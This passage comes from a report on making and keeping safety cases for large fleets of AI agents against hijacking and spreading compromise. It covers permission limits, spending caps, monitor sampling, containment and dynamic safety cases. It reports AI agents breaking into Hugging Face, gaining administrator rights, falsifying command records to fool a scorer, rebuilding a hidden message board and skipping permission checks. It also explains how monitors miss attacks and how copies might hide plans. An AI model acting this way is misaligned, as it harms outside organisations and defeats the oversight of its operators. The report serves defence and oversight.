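*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reduces wasted work by checking the whole program before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer". If a program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planning model where, so the model can try again. It could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies in advance. The other six depend on facts that may change, such as who can currently read a file. With the retries mostly switched off, CaMeLoT and CaMeL blocked the same 17 of 97 harmless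 tasks.

As of December 2026, no company appears to have announced that it runs CaMeL across a live fleet. Simpler limits are often optional. For example, the security company Sophos notes that users have to switch on OpenClaw's sandbox themselves.

### Protecting updates and the management layer

Permission limits are of little use if an attacker can push an update that removes them. A signed update carries a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Each agent's machine checks the code and refuses any update altered since the developer signed it. This stops an attacker who tampers with the download site, but not one who controls the signing system. The LiteLLM attackers stole publishing credentials from the build system, so a signing key stored there would probably have been stolen too. The company should keep the key on separate hardware and require two people to approve each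 use.

Gradual release limits the damage from a bad update that carries a valid signature. Suppose the company sends each update to 500 agents on the first day, 5,000 by the second and all 100,000 by the third. A malicious update noticed on the first day will have compromised 500 agents, half the company's limit, and one noticed on the second day will have compromised 5,000. Malware that does nothing for three days would get past this defence completely. Gradual release also delays urgent security fixes, so the company will want a faster route for emergencies. Attackers will want to use that route too, so it should require more approvals than the ordinary one.

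No single administrator account should be able to rewrite the agents' prompts, raise their spending limits and switch off the monitors. Separate administrator keys prevent an attacker who steals one account from doing all three. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the yearly chance of losing more than $10 million was 0.72%, of which 0.5 percentage points came from takeovers of the management layer. If the spending limits had their own keys, which the attacker did not obtain, and prevented four in five of those losses, the 0.5 points would fall to 0.1 and the total to 0.32%.

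That gain disappears if one person holds both sets of keys, or if the same password-reset system can recover them. The company could test for this by giving its red team one administrator's account and seeing what else the team can reach.

### Harmless actions that add up

Most of these designs check one agent or one session at a time. Muruaga's budgets apply to a single session, and Muruaga acknowledges as a limitation that an attack split across several sessions got through in testing. The problem is much worse in a fleet, because an attacker who controls 100,000 agents has at least 100,000 budgets. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that groups of agents may acquire abilities that no single agent has and nobody approved.

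One agent that loads a web page every second does no harm, but 100,000 agents loading the same page at that rate could take a small website offline. The Rule of Two wouldn't prevent this. In Meta's example of a safe research agent, the agent can read any page and contact any address, as long as it has no private data. Similarly, one agent can sensibly order a box of medical gloves, but thousands ordering at once could empty a supplier's warehouse.

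The office company needs limits on the whole fleet as well as on each agent. Suppose its agents buy $800,000 of supplies on a normal day and $1.5 million on the busiest day of the year. A limit of $2,000 per agent per day allows nearly every purchase, but would let a fully hijacked fleet spend $200 million in a day. The $100 limit from the earlier example would prevent this but block most ordinary purchases. The company could instead keep the $2,000 limit and cap the fleet's total spending at $2 million in any 24 hours.

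| Limits in force | 10 hijacked agents can spend | 1,000 can spend | 100,000 can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 per agent | $20,000 | $2 million | $200 million |
| $2 million for the fleet | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Both | $20,000 | $2 million | $2 million |

The per-agent limit keeps small attacks small, and the fleet cap keeps the largest possible loss in a day well below $10 million.

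A fleet-wide cap of $2 million in payments per 24 hours works only if the software counts correctly. If ten payment servers each keep their own total, the real cap is $20 million. If 1,000 agents request payments at the same instant, the software might check every request against the same remaining balance, so it has to reserve the money before it approves each payment. The cap should also apply to any 24-hour period, since a cap that resets at midnight would let an attacker spend $2 million just before midnight and another $2 million just after. If the counter fails, the software has to stop all payments.

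An attacker with 1,000 hijacked agents could also use up the cap to block every legitimate purchase for a day. A further limit of, say, $20,000 on payments to any new supplier until a person has checked that supplier would make this harder. The attacker would then need 100 fake suppliers to reach the cap, or would have to waste the money on real ones.

The company can cap only the actions it has thought to count, and only those of its own agents. An attacker who controls agents at 50 firms could stay under every firm's cap and still overwhelm one website. Reid and colleagues point out that as agents start to interact across organisations, the necessary controls go beyond what any single organisation can implement. In this case, the website would have to limit the requests it accepts.

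### Can an agent be useful without these permissions?

One objection to such limits is that useful agents need the permissions that make them dangerous. An assistant, for example, is of little use if it can't read outside mail, see a calendar and reply. According to The Next Web, connectors give agents all three of Willison's dangerous properties by default, and safeguards slow down agents that companies sell on speed. Products are also becoming more autonomous. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that Claude Code now defaults to auto mode, which asks the user for fewer approvals, on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans.

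Agents could keep their permissions if a person approved the risky steps, but this works only if requests are rare. If every office agent asked five times a day, employees would face 500,000 requests daily and would soon approve them without reading. CaMeL's developers, quoted by Willison, call this problem user fatigue. If agents asked only about new suppliers and unfamiliar addresses, perhaps once a week each, there would be about 20,000 requests per working day, or one for every five employees.

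The company can also grant a permission for only part of a task. Meta suggests that an agent could research something on the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files. This works for tasks with clear stages, but not for negotiating by email, where the agent has to keep reading messages, consulting private figures and replying.

A company may also accept the loss of usefulness for some work. Muruaga's rules lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the software refused them. Many companies would accept that loss for payments, though few would for booking meetings. The office company could let only 2,000 specialised agents pay suppliers, run those under strict rules, and remove the payment tool from the other 98,000, which would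 instead send purchase requests through a form with fixed fields.

The objection is hardest to answer for agents that work in the background for hours on open-ended tasks. Nobody can list in advance what such an agent will need, and stopping to ask defeats the purpose of letting it work in the background. Meta concedes that its rule fits these uses poorly. A company that wants such agents will have to give them broad permissions and rely more on fleet-wide caps and fast recall.

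## Whether monitoring would catch a spreading compromise in time

Spending caps and narrow permissions slow an attacker down, but somebody still has to notice the attack and stop it. The office company has promised to do both within two hours of the first compromise. It could use offline monitors, which read records of what agents have already done, or real-time monitors, which can block an action before it happens.

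### Anthropic's argument about its own agents

The closest published argument is still in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argues that harmful aims would probably not spread unnoticed among copies of Claude Opus 4.6 inside the company. The argument's premises are that the copies can communicate only through plain text that people or monitors watch, that somebody would notice unusual text if it reached hundreds of copies, and that most routes to catastrophe take at least a few days to become irreversible.

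A single copy could hardly cause a catastrophe within one session, so it would have to pass its aims or plans on to other copies. It might try to hide a plan inside innocent-looking text. Anthropic thinks Opus 4.6 is too weak at reasoning it doesn't write out to do this with a complex plan, though the company acknowledges that it has no direct evidence for part of this claim. Early attempts might also fail or make copies behave erratically, which would expose the plan sooner.

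The three premises are weaker for the office company. Its agents also communicate mainly in plain text, but employees use them to avoid reading all their mail, so a hostile message could pass through hundreds of inboxes before anyone looked at it. Theft is also faster than the catastrophes Anthropic has in mind. Without a cap, 1,000 hijacked agents that can each pay out $10,000 could take $10 million in minutes. With the fleet-wide cap of $2 million in any 24 hours, the same theft would take at least four days, so the cap can make Anthropic's premise about time true for payments. The cap doesn't protect private mail, which nobody can take back once it leaks.

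Anthropic itself acknowledges that its automatic monitors did not cover every internal use of the model, and that it had tested parts of its monitoring system but never the whole system. It also says it had made only a modest effort to find out how reliably employees report bad behaviour.

Two other limits matter most for a fleet under attack. The safeguards may be somewhat weaker against an attacker who poisons the training data with a plan for coordinating, although the copies would still have to cope with events the attacker had not foreseen. A hijacker can also supply a plan. In addition, Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage for outside customers, who own many fleets, and relied on users and researchers to report it.

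### Why Anthropic raised its rating

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) still rated the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. The second full Risk Report, published on 14 August according to The Next Web, raised the misalignment rating to low. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic thought its argument still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

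A commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), attributes the raised rating mainly to tests at the UK AI Security Institute in late July, in which Claude Mythos 5 took harmful action against real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts, but raising the rating was still reasonable. Unexpected model behaviour should lower confidence in the whole argument, even if it contradicts no particular step.

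The August argument depends heavily on detection. Anthropic reasons that a model with harmful aims would probably have to try several times, that some attempts would be visible to monitors, and that the company would notice at least one and act. Mowshowitz doubts this. Anthropic had failed to notice 141,006 test runs in which its models had internet access by mistake, including three in which they broke into real systems, until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The reasoning also applies less well to hijacking, because an outsider can practise elsewhere and then attack only once.

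Anthropic also offers indirect evidence about hijacking. Criminals already have a reason to hijack its agents, since anyone who could do so reliably could make them do ordinary work at someone else's expense. The company knows of no significant operation of this kind that has succeeded. This is mildly reassuring, but it assumes that someone would have noticed a successful operation.

### How much a sample misses

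In February, Anthropic's offline monitor for its coding agent read at least 10% of the prompts from most of the employees who used it. Suppose the office company also samples 10% of its agents' sessions, and its monitor recognises 5% of the hijacked sessions it reads. Each hijacked session then has a 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% chance of raising an alarm. If there are 200 such sessions and they are independent, the chance that all of them escape notice is

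(1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For a 95% chance of at least one alarm, the attacker would have to hijack about 600 sessions.

The sessions probably won't be independent, because an attacker can use the same text in all of them. Suppose the 5% means that the monitor always detects one attack text in 20 and never detects the other 19. The chance that all 200 sessions escape detection is then about 95%. It stays at 95% if the attacker hijacks 2,000 sessions, or if the company samples every session. A second monitor that works differently would help more than a larger sample.

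By August, Anthropic was running two offline monitors and sampling different kinds of internal traffic at very different rates. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists these rates. The last column below is a calculation for 200 independent cases, again assuming a monitor that recognises 5% of the cases it reads.

| Internal traffic | Share that a monitor reads | Chance that 200 cases all escape |
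|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and replies from common agent programs | 100% | under 0.01% |
| High-impact tool calls by common coding agents | 25% | 8% |
| Other reasoning and replies that involve tools | 5% | 61% |
| Other traffic that involves tools | 0.2% | 98% |
| Everything else | 0.02% | 99.8% |

According to the blog, all the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating happened in the kind of traffic it sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, even a monitor that recognised every case in its sample would miss all 200 cases about two-thirds of the time.

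Some agents were not monitored at all. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one sub-agent deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out only because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

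### False alarms and lost alarms

The company can't simply make its monitor more sensitive, because that would also raise more false alarms for staff to check. Its agents read 5 million documents a day. If the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff get 5,000 false alarms a day, and at ten minutes each, checking them would take about 100 people. To get only 50 false alarms a day, the company would need a monitor that wrongly flags no more than one document in 100,000.

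Anthropic's second stage of filtering leaves about 50 agent sessions a week for people to read. A filter like this can discard real attacks along with false alarms, and so can tired reviewers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that reviewers wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives.

A safety case should therefore report how often the whole process catches an attack. If a monitor flags 80% of test attacks, the filter keeps 60% of those, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they see, the company catches 43%. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that developers publish the share of test attacks that reach human review (48% in this example), the share of those that reviewers escalate, the share of output that is monitored, and the delay between an attack and its detection.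 The delay is especially important for a fleet. A monitor that catches every attack a week later can't support a claim that attacks are caught within two hours.

### Adding up weak signals

A monitor that watches agents one by one can miss harm that an attacker has divided among them.

Suppose 100 office agents normally average three minor alerts each per day, such as a first payment to a new supplier, and an attacker causes one extra alert per agent in a day. An agent with four alerts looks normal, since about a third of agents have four or more on an ordinary day. But the fleet's total is 400 alerts instead of the expected 300. If ordinary alerts arrive independently, the standard deviation of the total is √300, or about 17.3, so the total is 100/17.3 = 5.8 standard deviations above normal. Chance alone would produce a total this high less than once in ten million days.

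The benefit shrinks if ordinary alerts rise and fall together. For example, many agents may pay new suppliers at the end of the month. If such shared changes add a standard deviation of 30 alerts to the total, the same attack raises the total to only 2.9 standard deviations above normal.

Pooling alerts from the wrong agents can also hide an attack. All 100,000 agents together produce about 300,000 alerts a day, with a standard deviation of at least 548. An attacker who causes one extra alert at each of 1,000 agents raises that total by at most about 1.8 standard deviations. The company would do better to group alerts by something the attack needs, such as the same new supplier or outside address. But if it checks 10,000 groups a day and investigates every group whose total is more than three standard deviations above average, it can expect about 13 false alarms daily.

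Anthropic has found that pooling records works in practice. Attackers have used stolen accounts or access keys against the customers they belonged to, and Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Partly for this reason, it is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. But some customers have paid for or negotiated a promise that Anthropic keeps none of their data, so it can't pool their records.

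### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and the incident provides a real test of Anthropic's premises, even though the agents weren't Anthropic's. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI also published its own technical report.

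In May, an agent could not reach a file that its training task required, so it left a note asking for the file. It left the note in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI's agents shared. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the store became a message board. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents exchanging messages through the store. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

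The agents' activity overloaded the store on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had gained administrator rights, took the store offline and revoked their credentials. The incident leaders still did not understand why the message board mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had rebuilt the board in another part of the same software.

These agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, and agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. More than 50 agents joined the board within hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent made itself a coordinator, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

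The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found exposed credentials online and shared them on the board. The attack started early on 11 July, and by the afternoon agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. The agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories before the company cut them off on 13 July.

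Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to check whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* acknowledges that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its servers.

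Some agents also falsified their records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent ran one command but made it look as if it had run another. The investigators found only small tests of this technique, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. More careful falsification would have been harder to find, so the true share may be higher.

### What the incident can and can't support

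The agents communicated in readable text, and people came across their messages twice before the attack, much as one would expect from Anthropic's argument. But the people who saw the messages did not stop the agents. A safety case therefore needs evidence that staff would see a spreading compromise, recognise it, and have the authority to act.

The incident also casts doubt on the premise about time. The agents went from their first leak of Hugging Face data to running code on its servers within a day, and nobody could undo the copying of private code. This wasn't a catastrophe of the kind Anthropic discusses, so it doesn't refute the premise for those cases, but it does suggest that a company guarding against smaller harms should not assume it has days to respond.

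No outsider hijacked these agents, so the incident is not an example of coordinated compromise and can't be used to estimate how often attackers succeed. OpenAI had also disabled the filters that detect dangerous cyber activity, to measure what the models could do, and the agents lacked the system prompts and automatic review that its products use. About 95% of the agents ran a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not test this, but thought the cyber filters would probably have blocked many of the actions.

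The incident shows that hundreds of copies can work together for days through a channel nobody planned. It also suggests that an outsider who hijacked the coordinator could have sent requests that reached perhaps a third of the other agents. Those agents might have refused a request that didn't help with their own tasks, since they joined the attack partly because they expected it to help with them.

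Wijk and colleagues used AI agents for the investigation because reading everything themselves would have taken far too long. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and the investigators could not rule out that their own agents had lied. This is another reason for the office company to keep logs that no agent can change. It should also run its monitors on a different model from its fleet.

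### Agents that left messages for later runs

A second incident, at the UK AI Security Institute, involved agents in separate test runs. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, whose maintainer rejected the code.

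One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The institute had isolated the runs from its other systems, but any agent that can write to a public website can leave messages there for later agents. If the office company divides its fleet into groups, it also has to consider the outside sites that agents in different groups visit.

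The activity began on 25 July, but UK AISI did not notice it until 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. UK AISI says it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, which might have blocked the behaviour sooner.

### Containment time and speed of spread

Containment time starts at the first compromise, and in recent incidents most of it passed before the first alarm.

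| Incident | From start to alarm | From alarm to containment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, from the rebuilt message board | 11 days | about 1 day |
| UK AISI's tests | about 3 days | under 1 hour |
| Contractors' misuse of an Anthropic access key, April 2026 | about 2 weeks | 90 minutes |

The first row counts from 8 July to the alert on 19 July. Counting from the 27 June alert instead would put containment more than three weeks after an alert. A company that starts its drills at the alert would measure only the last column, and could report a containment time of one hour when the real figure was three days.

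Whether a containment time is short enough depends on how fast the compromise spreads. If the reproduction number R is above 1, the number of compromised agents keeps doubling until few clean ones are left. With a doubling time d and n₀ agents hijacked at the start, the attack reaches the company's limit of 1,000 after

t = d × log₂(1,000/n₀)

| Doubling time | From 1 agent to 1,000 | From 50 agents to 1,000 |
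|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 5 hours | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 2 hours | 20 hours | 8 hours 40 minutes |
| 1 day | 10 days | 4.3 days |

A two-hour containment time would be fast enough in every row except the first, while OpenAI's 12 days would be too slow in all of them. OpenAI's message board grew from one agent to more than 50 in a few hours, roughly doubling every hour, although agents may join a message board more readily than they obey an attacker.

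An attacker who emails everyone at once or poisons an update doesn't have to wait for the compromise to spread. People can't respond fast enough to such an attack, so the company has to rely on its permission limits and on monitors that act automatically. In August 2026, Anthropic described a real-time monitor for its tests that blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built it to catch models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. The office company would need a monitor that recognises hijacking during ordinary work, which is harder because reading outside mail and paying new suppliers are part of the job.

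### Deciding to stop the fleet

On-call staff may hesitate to stop 100,000 agents because of one ambiguous alert. Suppose a four-hour stop costs $200,000 in lost work, and an attack that continues costs $10 million. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 2%. Freezing only payments and outgoing mail might cost $20,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.2% if it prevents the same loss. The company should agree on these thresholds in advance so that on-call staff have permission to act on a weak warning.

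If false stops are frequent, employees will also find ways to keep their agents running. An attacker could set off alarms on purpose to disrupt the business. Partial freezes reduce both problems, as long as they cover whatever the attacker wants.

An emergency stop has to reach agents in the middle of a task, any sub-agents they have started, and jobs they have scheduled. It also has to work if an attacker controls the ordinary administrator accounts, so the company needs a separate way to cut off the model, the payment system and outgoing mail.

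The company has to revoke every credential that a hijacked agent could have read, including credentials for other companies' services. That may not be enough, so it also has to remove the attacker's instructions from saved notes and shared files before it restarts anything.

OpenAI's first attempt at containment failed even though it revoked credentials and shut down the compromised store. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the company also deleted the message board, but the agents re-created it by another method. OpenAI notes that these agents had trained during the weeks when the earlier board existed. They may have learned to look for one, and if so, cleaning files would not have removed that behavior. When a company suspects that the model itself has changed, it needs to return to an older version. The office company could restart a few hundred agents first,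 watch them for a day, and count the attack as contained only if the compromise doesn't return.

### Agents that customers run themselves

A model's developer can do much less about agents that its customers run. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off a customer's access within minutes. This stops the agents from using the model, but it also stops legitimate work, perhaps at a hospital or a bank. The developer usually can't search the customer's shared files for hostile instructions, cancel the agents' passwords or reverse their payments.

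Customers therefore have to finish the cleanup, and some will be slow. Suppose an attack affects 1,000 firms and 95% of them clean up within a day. The other 50 could still have hijacked agents that send hostile mail to everyone else. If the developer restores access for all 1,000 at once, the attack may start again.

Recall is harder still for models that anyone can download. The developer can publish a warning and a corrected version, but it can't switch off copies on other people's machines. To include such agents in its safety case, the developer would have to base its containment time on the customers slowest to respond, and it may have no way of knowing who they are.

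## Keeping the case valid as the fleet and its attackers change

The office company's safety case describes the fleet as it was on the day the risk owner approved the case. Within a few months the company could be running agents that nobody has tested. *Accountable partial understanding* points out that traditional safety cases assume a fairly stable system and body of evidence, and changes that people manage at their own pace. None of these assumptions holds for a fleet of agents.

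### What changes after approval

The company makes many of the changes itself. It rewrites the system prompt, adds tools, widens permissions and connects agents that used to work separately. Its employees find new uses for the agents, which write notes into shared memory all day.

Outsiders make other changes, sometimes without notice. The company rents its model, and *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that a system may fail a test it passed the day before because the provider quietly updated the model. The tools and add-ons around an agent also change on their own schedule, as *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes. Attackers invent new techniques, which can make the evidence out of date even if the fleet stays the same. A safety claim can therefore lapse without any visible failure, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* observes.

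Each kind of change voids some evidence and leaves the rest intact.

| Change | Evidence it voids | Evidence that usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Red-team results, estimates of R, tests of monitors that read the model's reasoning | Spending caps, division into groups, controls on updates |
| New system prompt | Red-team results, estimates of R | The same, plus evidence about who trained the model and on what data |
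| New or changed tool | The list of what a hijacked agent can do, red-team results for tasks that use the tool | Limits in other tools, controls on updates |
| New shared memory | Estimates of R, drills in removing an attacker's instructions | Spending caps, red-team results for text from outside |
| Wider permissions | The estimate of loss per agent | Red-team results on how often attackers get in |
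| Different mix of agents or links between them | Estimates of R and of joint failure, proof that groups are separate | Red-team results for each type of agent |
| New users or tasks | The operating record, the monitor's rate of false alarms | Spending caps, controls on updates |
| New attack technique | Red-team results, estimates of R, the operating record | Limits that software enforces, unless the technique targets that software |

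A new model version creates the most work because it voids the red-team results, which took people hundreds of hours to produce. The limits in the payment software hold through nearly any change except one to that software or to the permissions around it. Shared memory changes a little every hour, so the company never has an obvious moment to retest.

### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case includes a plan for detecting when the case no longer holds and repairing the part that failed. Denney and colleagues first proposed the idea, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), and Cârlan and colleagues adapted it to frontier AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes their version as a partly automated system that links each claim to live measurements. The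 office company could build one in four steps.

The company would start by writing down the safety case's *validity conditions*, the facts about the fleet and its attackers that must stay true for the argument to hold. Examples might be that every agent runs version 7 of the model, that agents can pay only through the purchasing tool, and that finding a text that hijacks more than 1% of the fleet costs an attacker at least $80,000. A map of each agent's dependencies would help the company find these conditions. For such a map, *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) lists models, prompts, tools, data sources, permissions, schedules and whoever uses the agent's output.

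The next step is to attach *indicators* to the conditions. These are measurements with a threshold, each tied to a claim in the safety case, and UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires them. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that some indicators count harm that has already happened, while others give early warning. They note that the standard does not accept the first kind alone. To count past harm, the office company could record confirmed hijackings each week. For early warning, it could track how many agents hold the payment permission and how many obey the harmless test messages it sends to real inboxes. The attacker's costs are harder to measure, but the company could offer a $40,000 reward for any text that hijacks more than 1% of a test fleet.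 If people keep claiming the reward, such texts probably cost less than $80,000 to find.

The company then decides what will trigger a review. *R-BED* (2026) distinguishes reviews on fixed dates, continuous monitoring, scheduled attempts to break the argument, and reassessment after particular events. Rerunning every test all the time is unnecessary, but it is hard to decide how big a change should trigger a review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that every certificate state the conditions it rests on and what would count as a material change, but notes that there is no consensus yet on what should trigger a new certification. The company would have to set its own rule, such as reviewing the case whenever the model changes, a tool gains the ability to send data outside, or more than 1% of agents obey a test message.

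Finally, the company *re-argues only the affected part* of the case. A method in *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) traces which claims depend on the changed component and marks each part of the case "revise", "recheck" or "reuse". Suppose the company gives its sales agents a shared notebook. It has to revise the claim that spread dies out, because it had assumed that no such channel existed. It has to recheck the claim about recall, since a drill now has to clean the notebook too. It can reuse the evidence about spending limits. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes software that saves further work by stopping when a rerun gives the same result as before. If the new estimate of R is still within the limit, the company doesn't have to recheck anything that depends on it.

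Someone still has to read the revised argument. Jaradat and Graydon (2014) note in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* that a change can make an old claim nonsensical or irrelevant to the system's current purpose. The claim that "no agent in sales can write to another agent's memory" would be false once the notebook exists, even if every old test still passed.

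During the review, the company can restrict the fleet. For vehicles, Ratiu and colleagues mention lower speeds, a smaller operating area and, in an extreme case, grounding every vehicle. The office company could make the notebook read-only until it has measured R.

The indicators can all look normal while the claim is false. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge this for vehicles, and it is a bigger problem with attackers, who have a reason to keep the indicators looking normal. They suggest also counting the cases in which something went wrong and no lower-level indicator gave warning, but the company then learns about a gap from a loss. A red team can reveal the gap with less harm. If the team hijacks 2,000 agents in an exercise and no indicator changes, the company needs different indicators.

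### When releases come faster than tests

A dynamic safety case works only if the company can gather new evidence before the next change arrives. Suppose it releases a new version of its agents every Monday, and a full round of red-teaming takes ten days. Testers who start on the day of release finish on Thursday of the following week, three days after the next version is released. If they then start on whatever version is live, their latest results are always for a version one to three releases old. With a second team, the company could test every version and cut the lag to one or two releases, but it would still never have results for the version its employees are using.

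Some agent software changes much faster than this. OWASP's 2026 report tracked 53 agent projects, and Help Net Security reports that seven of them released updates at least daily. The fastest, trycua/cua, averaged a release every eight hours, which would mean 30 new versions during a ten-day test. Most of the projects were slower, and a company can skip releases, but any release it skips may contain a security fix.

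Faster automated tests could catch some of the weaknesses introduced by a change to the fleet. *AI Assurance* recommends that every change to the code, model or prompt trigger a set of tests, with a minimum score for release. Replaying 10,000 recorded attacks overnight would show whether a new version had become vulnerable to any of them. An automated adaptive attack on each version could find some new weaknesses, but would probably miss others that skilled people could find in ten days.

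The pass mark also matters. Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U", which includes showing that the new version has no statistically significant decline. This is too easy to satisfy, because a comparison with 1,000 attempts on each version would miss a doubling of the attack success rate from 1% to 2% about half the time. The company should instead have to show that the new version is not worse by more than a stated margin, as Lee and colleagues do in another pattern for comparing systems. With a margin of half a percentage point, this would take about 5,000 attempts on each version, which a program could make overnight.

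The company could also rely more on claims that survive updates. The claim that the fleet can't spend more than $2 million in any 24 hours depends on the payment software, so weekly model changes don't affect it. *R-BED* credits such a control only if there is evidence that it works and something outside the model enforces the limits on what the system may do. The company could update the model weekly but change its payment software, account boundaries and emergency stop only once a quarter, testing them thoroughly each time. However, these controls mostly limit the loss, not the number of compromised agents.

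*Slower releases* give the testers time to catch up. With a release every 30 days and a test that takes ten, the evidence would apply to the live version for 20 days of each cycle. The company could do better by holding each version back until its tests were complete. Two teams running overlapping tests could then support weekly releases, each ten days late. The evidence would always match the live software, but it would not cover notes in the agents' memory or attacks that had appeared since testing began.

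*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends weighing the risk of an update against the risk of not updating, which may be greater if someone has found a critical flaw. Urgent fixes would therefore have to skip the ten-day test, which is also risky. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty configuration update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers on 19 July 2024. To reduce that risk, an urgent fix could go to 500 agents for an hour before it goes to the other 99,500.

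Controls outside the model seem to deserve the most effort of the three, because the company can't speed up human attackers much or stop its suppliers from making changes. Automated tests would then catch obvious declines, and the company could save its ten-day exercises for major versions.

### What a clean operating record shows

If nobody has taken over the fleet in a year of real use, the company may want to count that year as evidence. Software engineers examined this kind of argument closely when computers began to fly aircraft.

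Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing, so engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

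Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because large faults show up early and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analysed the testing of a military-style command and control program. After 40 failures, its total running time was about 22 times its estimated average time between failures, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

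The office company might reply that it gathers experience much faster, since 100,000 agents working around the clock add up to 100,000 years of operation annually. This is a good argument about failures that strike agents one at a time. But for a takeover of more than 1,000 agents, the fleet is a single system, and a year of operation is one year of evidence. If the company starts out treating every possible rate of takeovers as equally plausible, the chance of another clean year after n clean years is

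n / (n + 1)

One clean year gives a 50% chance that the next will also be clean, and nine clean years give a 90% chance. The company would need 99 clean years to reach the 99% its claim requires.

Even these figures hold only if the future resembles the past. Butler and Finelli assume that each input has the same chance of causing a failure, and note that testing would take even longer if the chance varied. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that engineers had no way to convert it into a figure for another environment. An attacker can suddenly change the environment by sending inputs that the fleet has never received.

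The record may also be clean because no serious attacker has tried to compromise the fleet. Suppose the agents could only book meetings for most of the year and gained the power to pay suppliers in November. Ten months without an incident would be almost no evidence that the fleet can resist attacks in December, when criminals have a reason to attack. It is also possible that a patient attacker already controls some agents and is waiting to use them.

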